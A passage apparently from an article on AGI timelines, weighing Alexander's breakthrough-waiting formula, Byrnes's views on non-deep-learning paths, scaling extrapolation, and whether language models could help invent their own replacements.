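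The estimate depends heavily on which past advance one chooses. Alexander's list includes the multilayer perceptron, which he dates to 1967. If AGI needs a break as large as that one, the same formula gives a 25% chance of one within about 20 years. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come from something other than deep neural networks, so the multilayer perceptron might be the fairer comparison for his view. However, he wrote in 2023 that 10 or 20 years could be enough to develop a technique that doesn't yet exist. The formula also gives the chance of any major advance, not the particular one that AGI needs. If AGI needs two such advances, the wait would be longer.

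Alexander gives two reasons to expect less delay than the formula suggests: the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly, and AI systems can increasingly help them. As long as scaling works, he thinks forecasters should "extrapolate from current LLM scaling". If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the labs try ideas they already have, and then progress at about the old rate. This is the least certain part of his argument, because it assumes that one of those ideas will work and improve as quickly as transformers did.

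Language models might also design their own replacements. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that a scaled-up model wouldn't have to learn continually itself, because it could do the research needed to invent a method for doing so. He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks such models will struggle to go beyond the current paradigm. Tworek is betting that today's models can help build the architecture he hopes will replace them, and Core Automation plans to use AI agents to automate its own research.
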